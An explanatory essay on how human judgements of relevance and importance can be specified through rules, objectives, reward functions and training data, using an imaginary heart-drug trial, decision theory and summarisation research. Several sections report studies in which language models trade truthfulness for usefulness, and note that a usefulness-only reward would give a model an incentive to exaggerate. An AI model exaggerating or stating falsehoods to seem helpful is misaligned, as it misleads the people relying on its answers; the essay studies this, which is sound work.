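# Specifying human judgements of relevance and importance in reward functions and training data

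## What has to be specified, and three ways to specify it

Anyone who explains a subject, summarises a document or advises a client has to choose what to include. They have to judge the relevance of each piece of information, which is how far it bears on the reader's question or decision, and its importance, which is its priority when there isn't room for everything. They also have to identify needed background, the information the audience lacks and must have before the rest makes sense. People make these judgements all day, mostly without being able to say how.

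Artificial intelligence systems now do much of the same work. A developer who wants a system to judge relevance and importance well has to specify those judgements through formulas, scores or examples. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people actually want, are still studying whether these methods convey the judgements accurately. An engineer at IBM was working on a version of this question in 1958.

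### One drug trial, two readers

In an imaginary trial of a heart drug, researchers give 5,000 people the drug and 5,000 a placebo (a dummy pill), then follow everyone for three years. In the placebo group 200 people have a heart attack, compared with 150 in the drug group. Three people on the drug suffer a serious liver injury, and nobody on the placebo does. The full report runs to forty pages. Someone has to summarise it twice in 150 words, once for a patient deciding whether to take the drug and once for a cardiologist deciding whether to prescribe it. For each summary, the writer must decide how much space to give the benefit, the trial's method and the rare liver injury.

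A summary of this trial can be bad even if every sentence in it is true. A patient who reads only that the drug cut heart attacks from 4 in 100 to 3 in 100 doesn't learn about the liver damage. A patient who reads of "three cases of severe hepatotoxicity in the active arm" may be unable to use that fact, because the summary doesn't explain that hepatotoxicity is liver damage or that yellowing skin is a reason to call the doctor. For a cardiologist, a paragraph explaining what a heart attack is takes up space that should have gone to the trial's method.

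Checking each sentence against the full report catches none of these failures. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that omissions are especially hard to check for because they leave no passage in the summary to inspect. Their method swaps one fact in the source for a plausible alternative and measures how much less probable the unchanged summary becomes to a language model, a program that has learned to predict text. The probability should drop more if the summary contains that fact than if it doesn't. But someone has to choose which facts to test, and that choice is the hard part of summarising the drug trial. Karkehabadi and colleagues treat it as outside their method's scope.

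Human writers also get it wrong, or at least make choices that are hard to defend. *Abstracts in high profile journals often fail to report harm* (Bernal-Delgado and Fisher, 2008) examined a random sample of 363 trials published in leading medical journals in 2003. The main text reported some harm in 243 of them, but only 130 of those 243 abstracts (53.5%) did. Where the harm was statistically significant, meaning that chance would rarely produce so large a difference, 41 of 54 abstracts reported it. Not every omission is a mistake, because "harm" covered any adverse consequence, and a short abstract may do well to leave out minor ones such as a few headaches. The apparent basis for the selection is more troubling, because once Bernal-Delgado and Fisher accounted for statistical significance, abstracts were not detectably more likely to report harm that included deaths.

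A filter of that kind would remove the liver injury. With two groups of equal size, chance alone would put all three cases in the drug group one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½), which is above the usual cut-off of one in twenty. The current guidance on reporting trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, acknowledges that randomised trials cannot detect differences between groups in rare harms, but still asks researchers to report the adverse events they observe. An earlier guideline in the same series, *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts*, warned that leaving side effects out of an abstract could seriously mislead readers about a trial.

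An AI system produced similar failures when physicians tested it on real patient records before its deployment. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries of patient charts. The comments included 46 complaints of missing information, 17 of irrelevant information and only 5 of hallucination (statements that the source does not support). One physician noted that a summary left out a patient's work-up for a kidney transplant. Another objected to a list for a colonoscopy that included bunions and chicken pox. The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which had room for about 8,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), so these counts are a poor guide to how often current systems omit things. The tool also used one fixed prompt for everybody, although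 emergency physicians and primary-care physicians look for different things in a chart. Kahl and colleagues think this probably caused some of the omissions. A newer model wouldn't by itself fix that problem.

Unsupported claims can be a bigger problem than omissions. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had three language models summarise 200 real trials for healthcare providers, for patients and for payers such as insurers. Williams says providers need dosing and adverse events, patients need risks set against benefits in plain language, and payers need the main results and how the treatment compares with others. The summaries scored worst on unsupported claims, at 1.55 on a scale from one to three, where three is best. That result rests on one annotator and 51 annotated cases. Williams also gave the models seven fields from each trial's record, which partly decided in advance what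 mattered, and none of the seven was a dedicated list of adverse events. That choice may also have affected the result.

The background a reader needs has its own dataset, *PERCS* (Salvi, Chawla and colleagues, 2025), which pairs 500 medical abstracts with four summaries each, for laypeople, pre-medical students, researchers from other fields and medical experts. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and two physicians corrected them. For an abstract on C-reactive protein, a marker of infection, the lay version mentions "a certain protein" whose level usually rises when there is an infection in the body, the student version describes a substance that the liver produces in response to inflammation, and the expert version uses the name without explaining it. The physicians worked from a list of error types that included skipping notable side effects, using jargon for lay readers and oversimplifying for experts.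 These errors are close to the failures in the drug-trial summaries, which suggests that people who read such summaries professionally recognise them, but the list does not provide a method for finding them.

### Rewards, data and proxies

A language model gets its behaviour from training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs by some standard. Training data are the examples used in training. For the drug trial, they might be thousands of earlier trial reports, each with a summary by a good medical writer for the model to imitate.

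A reward function is a different kind of standard, a rule that gives each output a numerical score, which training then increases. It can be written r(x, y), where x is the material the system receives and y is the summary it writes. If x contains only the trial report, then x is the same for the patient and the cardiologist, and r has to give any particular summary the same score for both. More training doesn't help, because r has no term for who is reading.

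Nobody has written down an r that measures "a good summary for this patient", so developers often fit one to human judgements. They show people two summaries of the same report, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to give summaries scores that predict the answers. They then train the system that writes the summaries to produce text that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

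A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the judgement they want. The European guidance document *Summaries of Clinical Trial Results for Laypersons* (2017) has an annex with examples of readability tests for different countries. Readability formulas commonly count the length of words and sentences, which is related to whether a patient will understand a summary. But deleting the sentence about liver injury, with its long medical words, may well improve the score. Bernal-Delgado and Fisher had no direct measure of how much a harm mattered clinically, so as a proxy they recorded whether the trial reported deaths. The three liver injuries would not count on that measure if nobody died of them.

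### Three meanings of "specify"

When people argue over whether anyone can specify relevance or importance, they often have different things in mind.

The plainest way is an explicit rule that a machine can apply to a text without further help. Hans Peter Luhn of IBM described one in *The Automatic Creation of Literature Abstracts* (1958). His program scored the words of an article by their frequency and distribution, used those scores to rate the sentences, and printed the highest-scoring sentences as an "auto-abstract". Part of the appeal was that the rule always gave the same article the same abstract, while abstracts written by people varied with the abstracter's background.

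Luhn went into more detail later that year. The machine treats a set portion of the most frequent words as significant, then rates each sentence by how many of them it contains and how close together they are. In the report of the drug trial, "drug", "heart" and "placebo" appear on every page, and "liver" perhaps in one paragraph. The sentence about liver injury scores badly because the injury was rare in the trial and so is rarely mentioned in the report.

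A checklist is also a rule, and European law has separate ones for lay and technical summaries of trial results. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014, Annex V* (2014) lists what the lay summary must contain, starting with the trial's identification, the sponsor's contact details and general information such as where and when the trial took place. Annex IV covers the technical summary. Such lists guarantee that certain headings appear, but they can't determine how many of the 150 words should go to the liver injury, or what a particular patient needs to have explained. Kuhlen, in *Intellectual and Machine Text Understanding*, quotes abstracting guidelines that give no concrete suggestions about what to select and leave the choice to the competence of the individual abstracter. *For the record*, a review of automated note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare,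 argues that transcription requires fidelity to what people said, but choosing what is clinically relevant takes judgement.

"Specify" can also mean stating an objective but leaving some of its quantities to be filled in. "Choose the 150 words that most improve this reader's decision, given what she already knows" may be exact, but no machine can apply it until someone supplies or estimates what she knows, what she is deciding and how she weighs a heart attack against a damaged liver. In the notation above, the reward becomes r(x, y, k), where k stands for these facts about the reader, which the trial report doesn't contain.

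Luhn also proposed an early scheme of this sort, in *A Business Intelligence System*, for sending new documents to the sections of an organisation that would want them. Each section described its activities and the information it needed, and the machine turned the description into a profile, a pattern of words. When a new document's pattern matched the profile closely enough, the machine announced the document to that section. If the section asked for the full document, the machine added the document's pattern to the profile. Older patterns gradually lost influence because the system required a closer match for them. The matching rule was fixed in advance, but readers specified their own interests, first by describing them and then by choosing documents. The profile recorded which subjects a section cared about but not what its members already knew, so a cardiologist with a strong interest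 in the heart drug could keep receiving papers whose contents she already knew.

An objective with open quantities improves on a bare rule because it identifies what a developer has to find out, but finding it out is then most of the difficulty. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch et al., 2026) describes an earlier system that takes a shortcut. It weights each missing medical fact by its effect on a simulated diagnosis, using that effect as a proxy for importance.

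The remaining way to specify a judgement is to supply examples or ratings and let a model generalise from them. Lin and colleagues did this to catch important facts missing from AI-written hospital summaries. They took the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions, 2.9 million sentences in all, along with the summary a clinician had written of each stay. A language model labelled each sentence's content as absent from the clinician's summary, indirectly reflected in it or directly stated. Lin and colleagues then trained a smaller model to predict, from the whole record, the probability that a clinician would include a given sentence's content. For a new patient, their system keeps the 100 highest-scoring sentences, has a language model check each one against the AI-written summary, and flags those the summary doesn't cover.

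In a blinded review of 25 admissions, two clinicians examined the ten top-ranked flags from this detector and from a rival that asked a language model to judge importance. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary for the trained detector and 3.3 for the rival. The sample is small, and requiring only one clinician to agree is a lenient standard, but the detector did find omissions that doctors cared about without being given a definition of importance.

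### Objections to rules and objections to learning

Even if no set of rules can capture relevance, people may still be able to recognise a good summary, and a model may still be able to learn from the summaries they write. The familiar objection to rules is that each one gives the wrong answer in some case. In the drug trial, a rule that drops harms short of statistical significance omits the liver injury, while a rule that includes every adverse event hides it among headaches and colds. But the abstracters in Kuhlen's guidelines produced abstracts without a rule for selection, and the clinicians whose summaries Lin and colleagues used also worked without one. Their writing is training data, whether or not anyone could state the principle behind it.

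Mathematically, a trained model is also a rule, since it is a fixed set of numbers that turns an input into an output. If the objection is meant to cover trained models too, it becomes a much stronger claim. It has to show that no function a computer can evaluate comes close to human judgement, or that no practical number of examples would lead training to a function that does. The failure of hand-written rules is fairly weak evidence for either claim, because trained models can be far more complex than any rule a person could state.

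The most obvious weakness of learning from examples is that the examples may not contain the judgement anyone wanted. Suppose a developer trained a model on the trials in Bernal-Delgado and Fisher's sample to predict which findings reach the abstract. Nearly half of the trials that reported harm in the text left it out of the abstract, so the model would learn that harms are often omitted. The detector that Lin and colleagues built has the same weakness. It learns salience, the importance that clinicians in fact gave to information, as shown by what they included. If clinicians have tended to leave out something that mattered, the detector will rank it low and won't flag an AI-written summary that also leaves it out.

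## Relevance: what bears on a question or a choice

To show that clinicians have left out something relevant, a critic needs an account of relevance that isn't based on what clinicians usually include. Philosophers, linguists, librarians and decision theorists have all offered such accounts, which differ mostly in how much someone has to know about the reader to apply them.

### Relevance in conversation

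The best-known account of relevance comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice, who proposed in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people in conversation generally follow a set of maxims, such as saying only what they believe and have evidence for. His maxim of relation reads, in full, "Be relevant."

Listeners infer a lot by assuming that speakers follow Grice's maxim "Be relevant." Suppose a patient asks whether she can start a heart drug and her doctor replies, "Your liver tests came back high." The reply doesn't literally answer her question, but she assumes it is relevant and infers that the drug is probably hard on the liver. The maxim explains her inference only because she can already tell what would make the reply relevant, and Grice never spelled out how she does that. Warstadt, Agha and Franke (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance*, note that he left the notion of relevance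 largely unexplored.

Linguists after Grice tied relevance to the question under discussion, the explicit or implicit question that a stretch of talk or text answers. On the strict version of this view, a remark is relevant only if it rules out one of the possible answers. Warstadt and colleagues object that "If it rains" is a relevant reply to "Is the picnic canceled?", although it rules out neither yes nor no. Much of a trial report is relevant in the same way. Three liver injuries among 5,000 people bear on whether the drug will harm a particular patient, even though they don't settle the question.

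In Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory, information is more relevant to someone the more positive cognitive effects it has on her and the less effort it takes to process. Cognitive effects include drawing new conclusions and strengthening or giving up old beliefs. A patient who has to look up "hepatotoxicity" reaches the same conclusions as one who reads "liver damage", but with more effort, so the plain wording is more relevant to her.

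Sperber and Wilson present this as a way of comparing pieces of information without assigning them numbers. The comparison is easy when one sentence has more effect for the same effort. It is much harder when a writer considers adding a sentence about yellowing skin, which would help the patient draw further useful conclusions but also give them more to read. The theory provides no way to calculate how much extra effect justifies the extra effort, and a writer with 150 words needs one. Warstadt and colleagues make a similar complaint. Asked whether a wedding will be outside, a guest might say that it's cloudy, that the forecast said rain was likely, or that it has already started to rain. Relevance theory may be able to rank these replies, but it can't be used to work out how much more relevant the last is than the first. That gap is tolerable in an explanation of how people understand each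 other, but serious for anyone writing a reward function, which has to return a number.

### On topic or useful

Librarians faced a more practical version of the problem, because they had to decide which documents to give people. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Rakow, 2023) surveys work on relevance since about 1960 in information retrieval, the study of how to find documents for people. The information scientist Tefko Saracevic distinguished several relations that are all called relevance. Topical relevance is a match between the subject of a request and the subject of a document. Situational relevance is a match between the document and the user's task or problem. Two other relations match the document to what the user already knows and to what she is trying to achieve.

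All of a forty-page drug trial report is topically relevant to a search for the drug's name, but only a few lines are situationally relevant to a patient who has to decide on treatment by Friday. Luhn's profiles measured only topical relevance.

William Cooper tried to define relevance exactly in 1971. On his account, a sentence is relevant to a conclusion if it belongs to a minimal set of premises that entails the conclusion, so that the conclusion no longer follows without it. For example, "This drug damages the liver of anyone with a certain hidden condition" and "You have that condition" together entail that the drug will damage your liver. Neither does so alone, so both are relevant. But the definition doesn't allow degrees of relevance, and it requires strict entailment. "Three of 5,000 people suffered liver injury" entails nothing about any particular patient, so the finding that matters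 most to a patient may not count as relevant. In 1973 Patrick Wilson tried to improve on Cooper's definition by including the person's situation, goals and existing information.

Rakow applies the situational idea to self-driving cars and defines the relevant as "what is necessary to know or to perceive in order to perform best", so what is relevant depends on the car's goals. A car approaching a pedestrian crossing has to brake if anyone wants to cross, so the number of pedestrians and the colour of their shirts are irrelevant. If the car also has the goal of saving time, the number becomes relevant, because a large group takes longer to cross and a detour may be quicker.

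A recent experiment with language models found a large gap between whether a fact is relevant and whether it is useful. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), groups of models chose among options using facts spread across the group. Individual members privately held the facts that supported the right choice, while several members shared decoys, facts that pointed towards a wrong one. The group's memory was limited, so a rule selected which facts to keep. Even with perfect relevance labels, giving priority to facts that bore on the decision criteria lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for a Qwen model and 31 points for a Llama model, compared with a rule without the relevance filter. The decoys bore on the criteria as much as the supporting facts did, so the filter let them in. Keeping only the supporting facts would have required knowing the right choice in advance. The test was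 deliberately hard, but a summary for a patient can go wrong in the same way, by including several relevant facts in favour of a drug and missing the one against it.

### What a fact is worth

One measure of relevance from decision theory is the value of information, which is the rise in expected utility from learning something before choosing. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the person concerned, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

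Suppose a patient may take the drug or leave it. Leaving it has utility 0. Taking it has utility +10 if her liver is healthy, and −100 if she has a hidden liver condition, which has a probability of 0.05. (These numbers are for easy arithmetic, and 0.05 is far above the rate of liver injury in the imaginary trial.) If she has to choose without knowing about her liver, taking the drug has an expected utility of

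0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5.

That beats 0, so she takes it. If she can find out about her liver first, she takes the drug when she is healthy and leaves it when she isn't, which gives

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5.

The fact about her liver is therefore worth 9.5 − 4.5 = 5. In general, where *a* is an action and *f* is what she might learn,

value of *f* = E[ maxₐ E(utility of *a*, given *f*) ] − maxₐ E(utility of *a*).

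The left-hand term is what she can expect if she learns *f* and then chooses the best action, and the right-hand term is what she can expect if she chooses now.

On this measure, the number of hospitals in the trial is worth 0 to her if she would take the drug regardless. A fact about method has value only if it could change a choice. News that the trial had been badly run could do so, since it might change her mind about the benefit.

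The result depends heavily on the utilities. If the patient would rate the liver damage at −10 instead of −100, taking the drug uninformed has an expected utility of 9, and knowing about her liver is worth only 0.5. That is a tenth of what it was worth before, though the sentence about the liver and the probability are the same. If she would rate the damage at −300, she'd refuse the drug unless she could check her liver first, and knowing would be worth 9.5, because she could then take the drug if her liver was healthy. The value of knowing stops rising once the damage is rated at −190. The probability matters too. At the trial's own rate of 3 in 5,000, with the damage back at −100, knowing would be worth 0.06.

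So the formula can rank facts only after someone has supplied the possible actions, the probabilities and the utilities. Warstadt and colleagues say that needing actions and utilities may be a problem for decision-theoretic accounts of relevance. The trial report may help in estimating the probabilities, but not this patient's utilities.

Scoring facts one at a time can also miss facts that are valuable only together. Suppose the patient has never heard of any danger to the liver. If she learns only that the drug harms 5 in 100 people who have a condition she can't check for, she works out that taking it is worth 4.5 and still takes it. If she learns only that she has the condition, she doesn't know that it matters and also takes the drug. Each fact alone is worth 0, but together they are worth 5 because they let her avoid the harm. Cooper's minimal sets handle this better than separate scores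 because both facts are necessary premises. A developer could instead apply the value formula to whole summaries, but a forty-page report has too many possible summaries to check one by one, a difficulty closely related to the frame problem in philosophy.

### Weighing truth against usefulness

The calculation so far has assumed that the patient hears only true things. Someone who cares only about her choice might do better by exaggerating. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, put both concerns into one model of a speaker. They treat truthfulness as epistemic utility, which concerns what the listener comes to believe, and relevance as decision-theoretic utility, which concerns what she then does. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, a restatement of the model in code, gives the combined formula as

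U(u | w, A) = λ · U_R(u | w, A) + (1 − λ) · U_T(u | w) − C(u).

Here *u* is a statement the speaker might make, *w* is the state of the world, and *A* is the set of actions open to the listener. U_T is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. C is the cost of producing the statement. The weight λ runs from 0, for a speaker who cares only about truth, to 1, for one who cares only about usefulness.

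The relevance term U_R is the average reward the listener's choice would bring her in the real world, with each action weighted by how likely she would be to choose it given what she would believe after hearing *u*. The higher a statement's total, the more likely the speaker is to choose it, though he doesn't always choose the one with the highest total.

In the experiments, each participant played a guide advising a tourist, who had to pick one mushroom from a patch of three. The guide knew that green adds 2 points of tastiness, red 0 and blue −2, while spots add 1, a solid colour 0 and stripes −1. The tourist didn't know these values. The guide could make one claim about one feature, such as "Spots are +1", and the claim didn't have to be true.

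Take a patch with a red spotted mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3). Suppose the tourist starts out expecting every feature to be worth 0 and strongly favours whatever looks best to him. Leaving out the cost term, three possible messages come out like this:

| Message | True? | Relevance (U_R) | Total at λ = 0.35 | Total at λ = 0.55 | Total at λ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
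| "Spots are +1" | yes | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| "Spots are +2" | no | 0.99 | −0.30 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| "Green is +2" | yes | −0.67 | 0.42 | 0.08 | −0.42 |

The exaggeration about spots helps the tourist slightly more than the truth does, because it makes him more likely to pick the best mushroom. "Green is +2" is true but doesn't help him, because nothing in the patch is green. The guide would prefer this truth to the exaggeration at a low λ, but not at a high one. A guide with λ = 1 would be more likely to choose the exaggeration than either of the true messages. A reward function based only on usefulness would give a language model the same incentive to exaggerate.

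In Sumers and colleagues' first experiment, participants chose freely among 30 messages and pursued truth and usefulness jointly, without maximising either alone. In the second, participants said how inclined they were to say a given message or stay silent when truth and usefulness conflicted. They made a graded trade-off, giving up some of one for enough of the other. Linglib lists the best-fitting values of λ, the weight on usefulness. For participants with no instruction to favour either goal, λ was 0.55 in the first experiment and 0.75 in the second. It was 0.35 and 0.15 for those whom the researchers steered towards truth, and 0.85 and 0.90 for those they steered towards usefulness.

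This is good evidence that people care about both. It's weaker evidence for any particular exchange rate, because λ rose from 0.55 to 0.75 when the task changed from choosing a message to endorsing one. λ also depends on the scales, so the same behaviour would have produced a different value if the researchers had counted tastiness in tenths of a point.

The model explains why standards of accuracy depend on the occasion. People often round the time to a multiple of five minutes, because a difference of a couple of minutes doesn't affect what most listeners are about to do. But they give the exact time to someone who is setting a watch.

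Linglib also claims that relevance theory predicts λ = 1 and that the experiments falsify it. This seems premature, because the claim holds only if Sperber and Wilson's cognitive effects are the same as better choices, and they define these effects by what happens in a person's mind, whether or not she acts on it.

### Fitting the model to language models

In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) gave the mushroom task to seven language models and estimated λ from their answers. When the models chose freely among messages, the versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral trained with RLHF were more truthful and more helpful than the versions without it. Asking a model to write out its reasoning first often shifted it towards usefulness at the expense of truth. The λ of Mixtral's RLHF version rose from 0.50 to 0.85, and Llama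 2's from 0.68 to 0.90, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose only from 0.32 to 0.35.

In the endorsement task, GPT-4 Turbo did not endorse false statements, however useful, unless instructed to prioritise helpfulness. With that instruction, its answers were roughly similar to those of people given no instruction. It also tended to endorse true statements only when they were helpful.

Developers have long since replaced all these models, so the particular weights are weak evidence about current systems. The RLHF result is more interesting for specification, because the training seems to have moved both models towards decision-theoretic utility even though nobody gave the raters who compared answers a formula for it. But there were only two such pairs of models, and the prompt listed the value of every feature, which removed the hardest part of the task. A high score therefore shows that a model can use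 a listener's utilities once it has them, but not that it could work them out for a real patient.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted a related model to newer systems in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. Theirs is a model of polite speech, in which a speaker has to tell someone what he thinks of, say, her cake. He weighs being informative against making her feel good, and also cares about which of these goals he appears to have. Versions of Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models that reasoned before answering gave more weight to being informative and less to feelings. Prompting the models to be informative or kind shifted the weights in the expected direction, and more sharply than the same instructions shifted people's.

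Murthy and colleagues also followed two smaller open models through preference training. Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model appeared to matter more than the choice of feedback dataset or training method. If that held for relevance as well, collecting better comparisons might change less than a developer hoped. But the polite-speech model has no term for the listener's decision. An honest opinion of the cake is worth more to a baker who is about to enter it in a competition, but the speaker's utilities in this model would be the same either way.

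### No decision, or an unknown one

Some facts matter for choices the reader may face later, even if they don't bear on any choice now. A patient who has already decided to take the heart drug has no immediate use for the fact that yellow skin is a reason to call the doctor, but it may be the most useful fact in the summary if her skin later turns yellow. The value of information can cover this case if the writer also counts later decisions, each weighted by how likely it is to come up.

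Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, simulated a speaker that plans ahead like this. The speaker aimed only to increase the listener's rewards, not to be truthful. In each round, the listener chose among three coloured shapes from a set of nine. When the speaker considered only the three shapes in front of the listener, it told the truth 36% of the time. Its messages earned the listener 1.28 points in that round, but an average of only 0.52 over all 84 possible rounds, slightly less than a true statement picked at random (0.54). When the speaker planned for all nine shapes, it told the truth 53% of the time and the listener's average rose to 0.95. A speaker that planned this way and always chose its best message was always truthful.

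So people may value truth partly because they don't know what a listener will use the information for. However, these simulations had only nine shapes, and the computer could go through every possible round. Nobody can list all the decisions a heart patient might later make, or say how probable each one is.

A curious reader with no decision to make is a harder case, because every fact in the trial report then has a value of 0, including the main result. Yet people who read about a trial out of interest have firm views on which parts answer their questions. One fix is to treat the reader as choosing which answer is true, and to count a fact as useful if it brings her closer to the right one. Warstadt and colleagues point out that some decision-theoretic measures reduce to measures of information in this way.

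Warstadt and colleagues tested which measure of relevance matches people's judgements, using 12 short scenes that each included a yes-or-no question. In one, a burglar asks whether anyone is inside a house, and his accomplice answers that there's a light on, that he heard voices, or that the house has two entrances. Participants estimated the probability of "yes" before and after the answer, said how committed they were to each estimate, and rated the answer's relevance. The researchers kept data from the 220 participants who passed the checks.

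The best single predictor of the ratings was the Bayes factor, which is the odds of "yes" after the answer divided by the odds before it. If a reader moves from 50% to 80%, her odds go from 1 to 4, a factor of 4. If she moves from 95% to 99%, her odds go from 19 to 99, a factor of about 5.2. The Bayes factor is higher in the second case because the evidence is slightly stronger, even though her probability changes by much less. Another measure, the change in uncertainty, fails badly when a reader goes from 10% to 90%. It gives 0 because she is as uncertain as before, even though the answer has reversed her view.

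Including changes in commitment improved the predictions further. A reader who already thinks the drug is probably safe may not change her estimate after seeing a trial of 10,000 people, but she has more reason to trust that estimate. Some participants also called an answer relevant when it hadn't changed their own beliefs, perhaps because they were judging its relevance to listeners in general.

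Warstadt and colleagues had a question for every scene. If a reader wanted to know whether the trial had an even number of participants, the Bayes factor would be highest for a sentence that settled this. If a curious reader just asks for a summary of the trial, the Bayes factor can't be calculated until someone decides which questions the summary should answer.

Something similar happens when the reader does have a goal but the writer doesn't know it. Suppose the writer has room for one more sentence, and the reader is equally likely to be the patient or the cardiologist. A sentence about the liver is worth 5 to the patient and 1 to the cardiologist, who already knows most of it. A sentence about method is worth 0 to the patient and 8 to the cardiologist. On average the liver sentence is worth 3 and the method sentence 4, so a writer who maximises the average includes the method sentence,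 which the patient can't use.

The same arithmetic gives the value of asking who is reading. A writer who asks "Are you a patient or a doctor?" can give the patient the liver sentence and the cardiologist the method sentence, for an average of 6.5. That is 2.5 more than without asking, so the writer should ask unless the trouble to the reader outweighs that gain. But adding the two readers' numbers assumes that one point to the patient is worth the same as one point to the cardiologist, which decision theory does not guarantee.

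## Importance: what to keep when not everything fits

The report of the imaginary drug trial contains far more relevant facts than fit into 150 words. The benefit, the method and the liver injury are all relevant to a patient's choice, so the writer also has to judge how important each one is. The writer could rank them by value of information, but writers rarely know a patient's probabilities and utilities, and people who build summarising programs have mostly relied on quantities that are easier to measure.

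### Frequency, surprise and salience

Luhn's program for writing abstracts relied on word frequency, so the rare liver injury scored badly. Peyrard (2019), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, objects that features such as repetition only correlate with importance in the standard datasets, and that simple adversarial examples expose their weakness. Frequency also gives high scores to unimportant words. The most common word in the trial report is probably "the", and a program that counts words needs another criterion to exclude it.

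Surprise alone is no better as a measure of importance. In information theory, a message that had probability p of being sent carries −log₂ p bits of information, so improbable messages carry more. If the trial has an eight-digit registration number and all such numbers were equally likely, the number carries about 27 bits. The news that the drug prevents heart attacks carries only one bit for a reader who had given it a 50% chance, but any sensible writer would put it before the registration number.

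Graves, Ning and Basu (2019), in *An information theoretic model for summarization, and some basic results*, use a weather report to show that a less likely event isn't always more important. Smog may be less likely than a typhoon, but if both occur, the typhoon matters more. Probability still helps them decide what to leave out. A typhoon implies high winds and heavy rain, so a summary that mentions the typhoon can omit both.

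In the model used by Graves and colleagues, a report lists which events happened, a summary reveals a few of them, and the reader works out how likely the others are. Someone first gives a weight to each thing the summary might convey, such as "serious weather is coming". The best summary leaves the reader with the least doubt about the heavily weighted things. The weights can be anything, and Graves and colleagues show that any summary is the best one under some set of weights. Someone therefore has to decide what matters before the mathematics can help them find a good summary.

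Salience is what people actually treat as important. Early researchers measured it by asking people which parts of a text mattered or testing which parts they remembered, according to *Not Worth Mentioning?* (Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine, 2026). Direct ratings can differ a lot because people have different knowledge and different ideas of what "important" means. *What makes an entity salient in discourse?* (2025) therefore counts how many of five summaries of each document mention a given person or thing, on the assumption that one writer's accidental omission won't recur in the other four.

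Using five writers corrects for one writer's accidental choices but not for habits that all five share. If all five leave out harms that fall short of statistical significance, the liver injury scores 0 out of 5. (Citation counts have the same weakness as a measure of a scientific paper's importance.) As with relevance, a critic who thinks all five are wrong needs an independent definition of importance.

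### Peyrard's definition

Peyrard offers a definition of importance that needs only the source text and a description of what the reader knows. It treats a text as a set of units of meaning whose shares add up to 1. The source D has shares dᵢ, the summary S has shares sᵢ, and the reader's background knowledge K has shares kᵢ. Suppose the trial report has three units, with shares of 0.6 for the benefit, 0.3 for the method and 0.1 for the liver injury.

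A summary shouldn't repeat itself. Its redundancy is the amount by which its entropy, −Σ sᵢ log₂ sᵢ, falls short of the maximum, where sᵢ is the share of the summary given to unit i. With three units, the entropy is 0 bits if the summary states the benefit three times and nothing else, and reaches its maximum of about 1.58 bits if all three units get equal room.

A summary should also resemble its source. Peyrard calls this relevance, although it doesn't depend on anyone's question or choice, and measures it as Σ sᵢ log₂ dᵢ. On its own, this measure gives a higher score to a summary that covers only the benefit (−0.74 bits) than to one that keeps the source's proportions (−1.30 bits). Subtracting redundancy corrects this, and the combined score is highest when the summary's shares equal the source's.

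The remaining ingredient is informativeness, −Σ sᵢ log₂ kᵢ, which is high when the summary covers things the reader hardly knows. To bring source and reader together, Peyrard looks for a single weight f(d, k) for each unit and sets four requirements:

1. If two units are equally prominent in the source, the one the reader knows better gets the lower weight.
2. If the reader knows two units equally well, the one more prominent in the source gets the higher weight.
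3. Information adds up, so that log f = a · log d + b · log k + a constant.
4. The weights of all the units sum to 1.

The first requirement makes b negative, because a higher k has to lower f, and it is convenient to write b as −β. The second makes a positive, and Peyrard calls it α. Undoing the logarithms then leaves f proportional to d^α / k^β, and the fourth requirement fixes the constant:

target weight of unit *i* = (1/C) · dᵢ^α / kᵢ^β, where C = Σ dⱼ^α / kⱼ^β.

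The best summary has the shares closest to these targets. A summary's score is α times relevance plus β times informativeness, minus redundancy, plus a constant. The formula also gives little importance to "the", because the word is as common in everything else the reader has read as it is in the trial report.

Nearly all of the result comes from the third requirement. The first two determine only the signs of a and b, and other rules also meet those two requirements. For example, d × (1 − k), rescaled so that the weights sum to 1, also gives more weight to facts that are prominent in the source and unfamiliar to the reader, but it can rank the same facts differently.

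### The formula applied to the drug trial

Suppose a patient's doctor has told her that the drug prevents heart attacks, and she knows almost nothing about the method or the liver injury. Her K might be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With α and β both set to 1, each target is proportional to d/k, which is 0.75 for the benefit, 3 for the method and 1 for the injury. Dividing each value by their sum, 4.75, gives the first set of targets below.

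| Unit | Source (d) | K, knowledge only | Target | K, with an interest in harm | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Method | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Liver injury | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

If the targets are treated as shares of 150 words, the method gets about 95 words and the injury gets 32. The patient knows equally little about both, and the trial report contains three times as much about the method. The formula doesn't account for the fact that only the injury could put her in hospital. Lowering β to ½ reduces the injury's target to 0.16, which ranks last.

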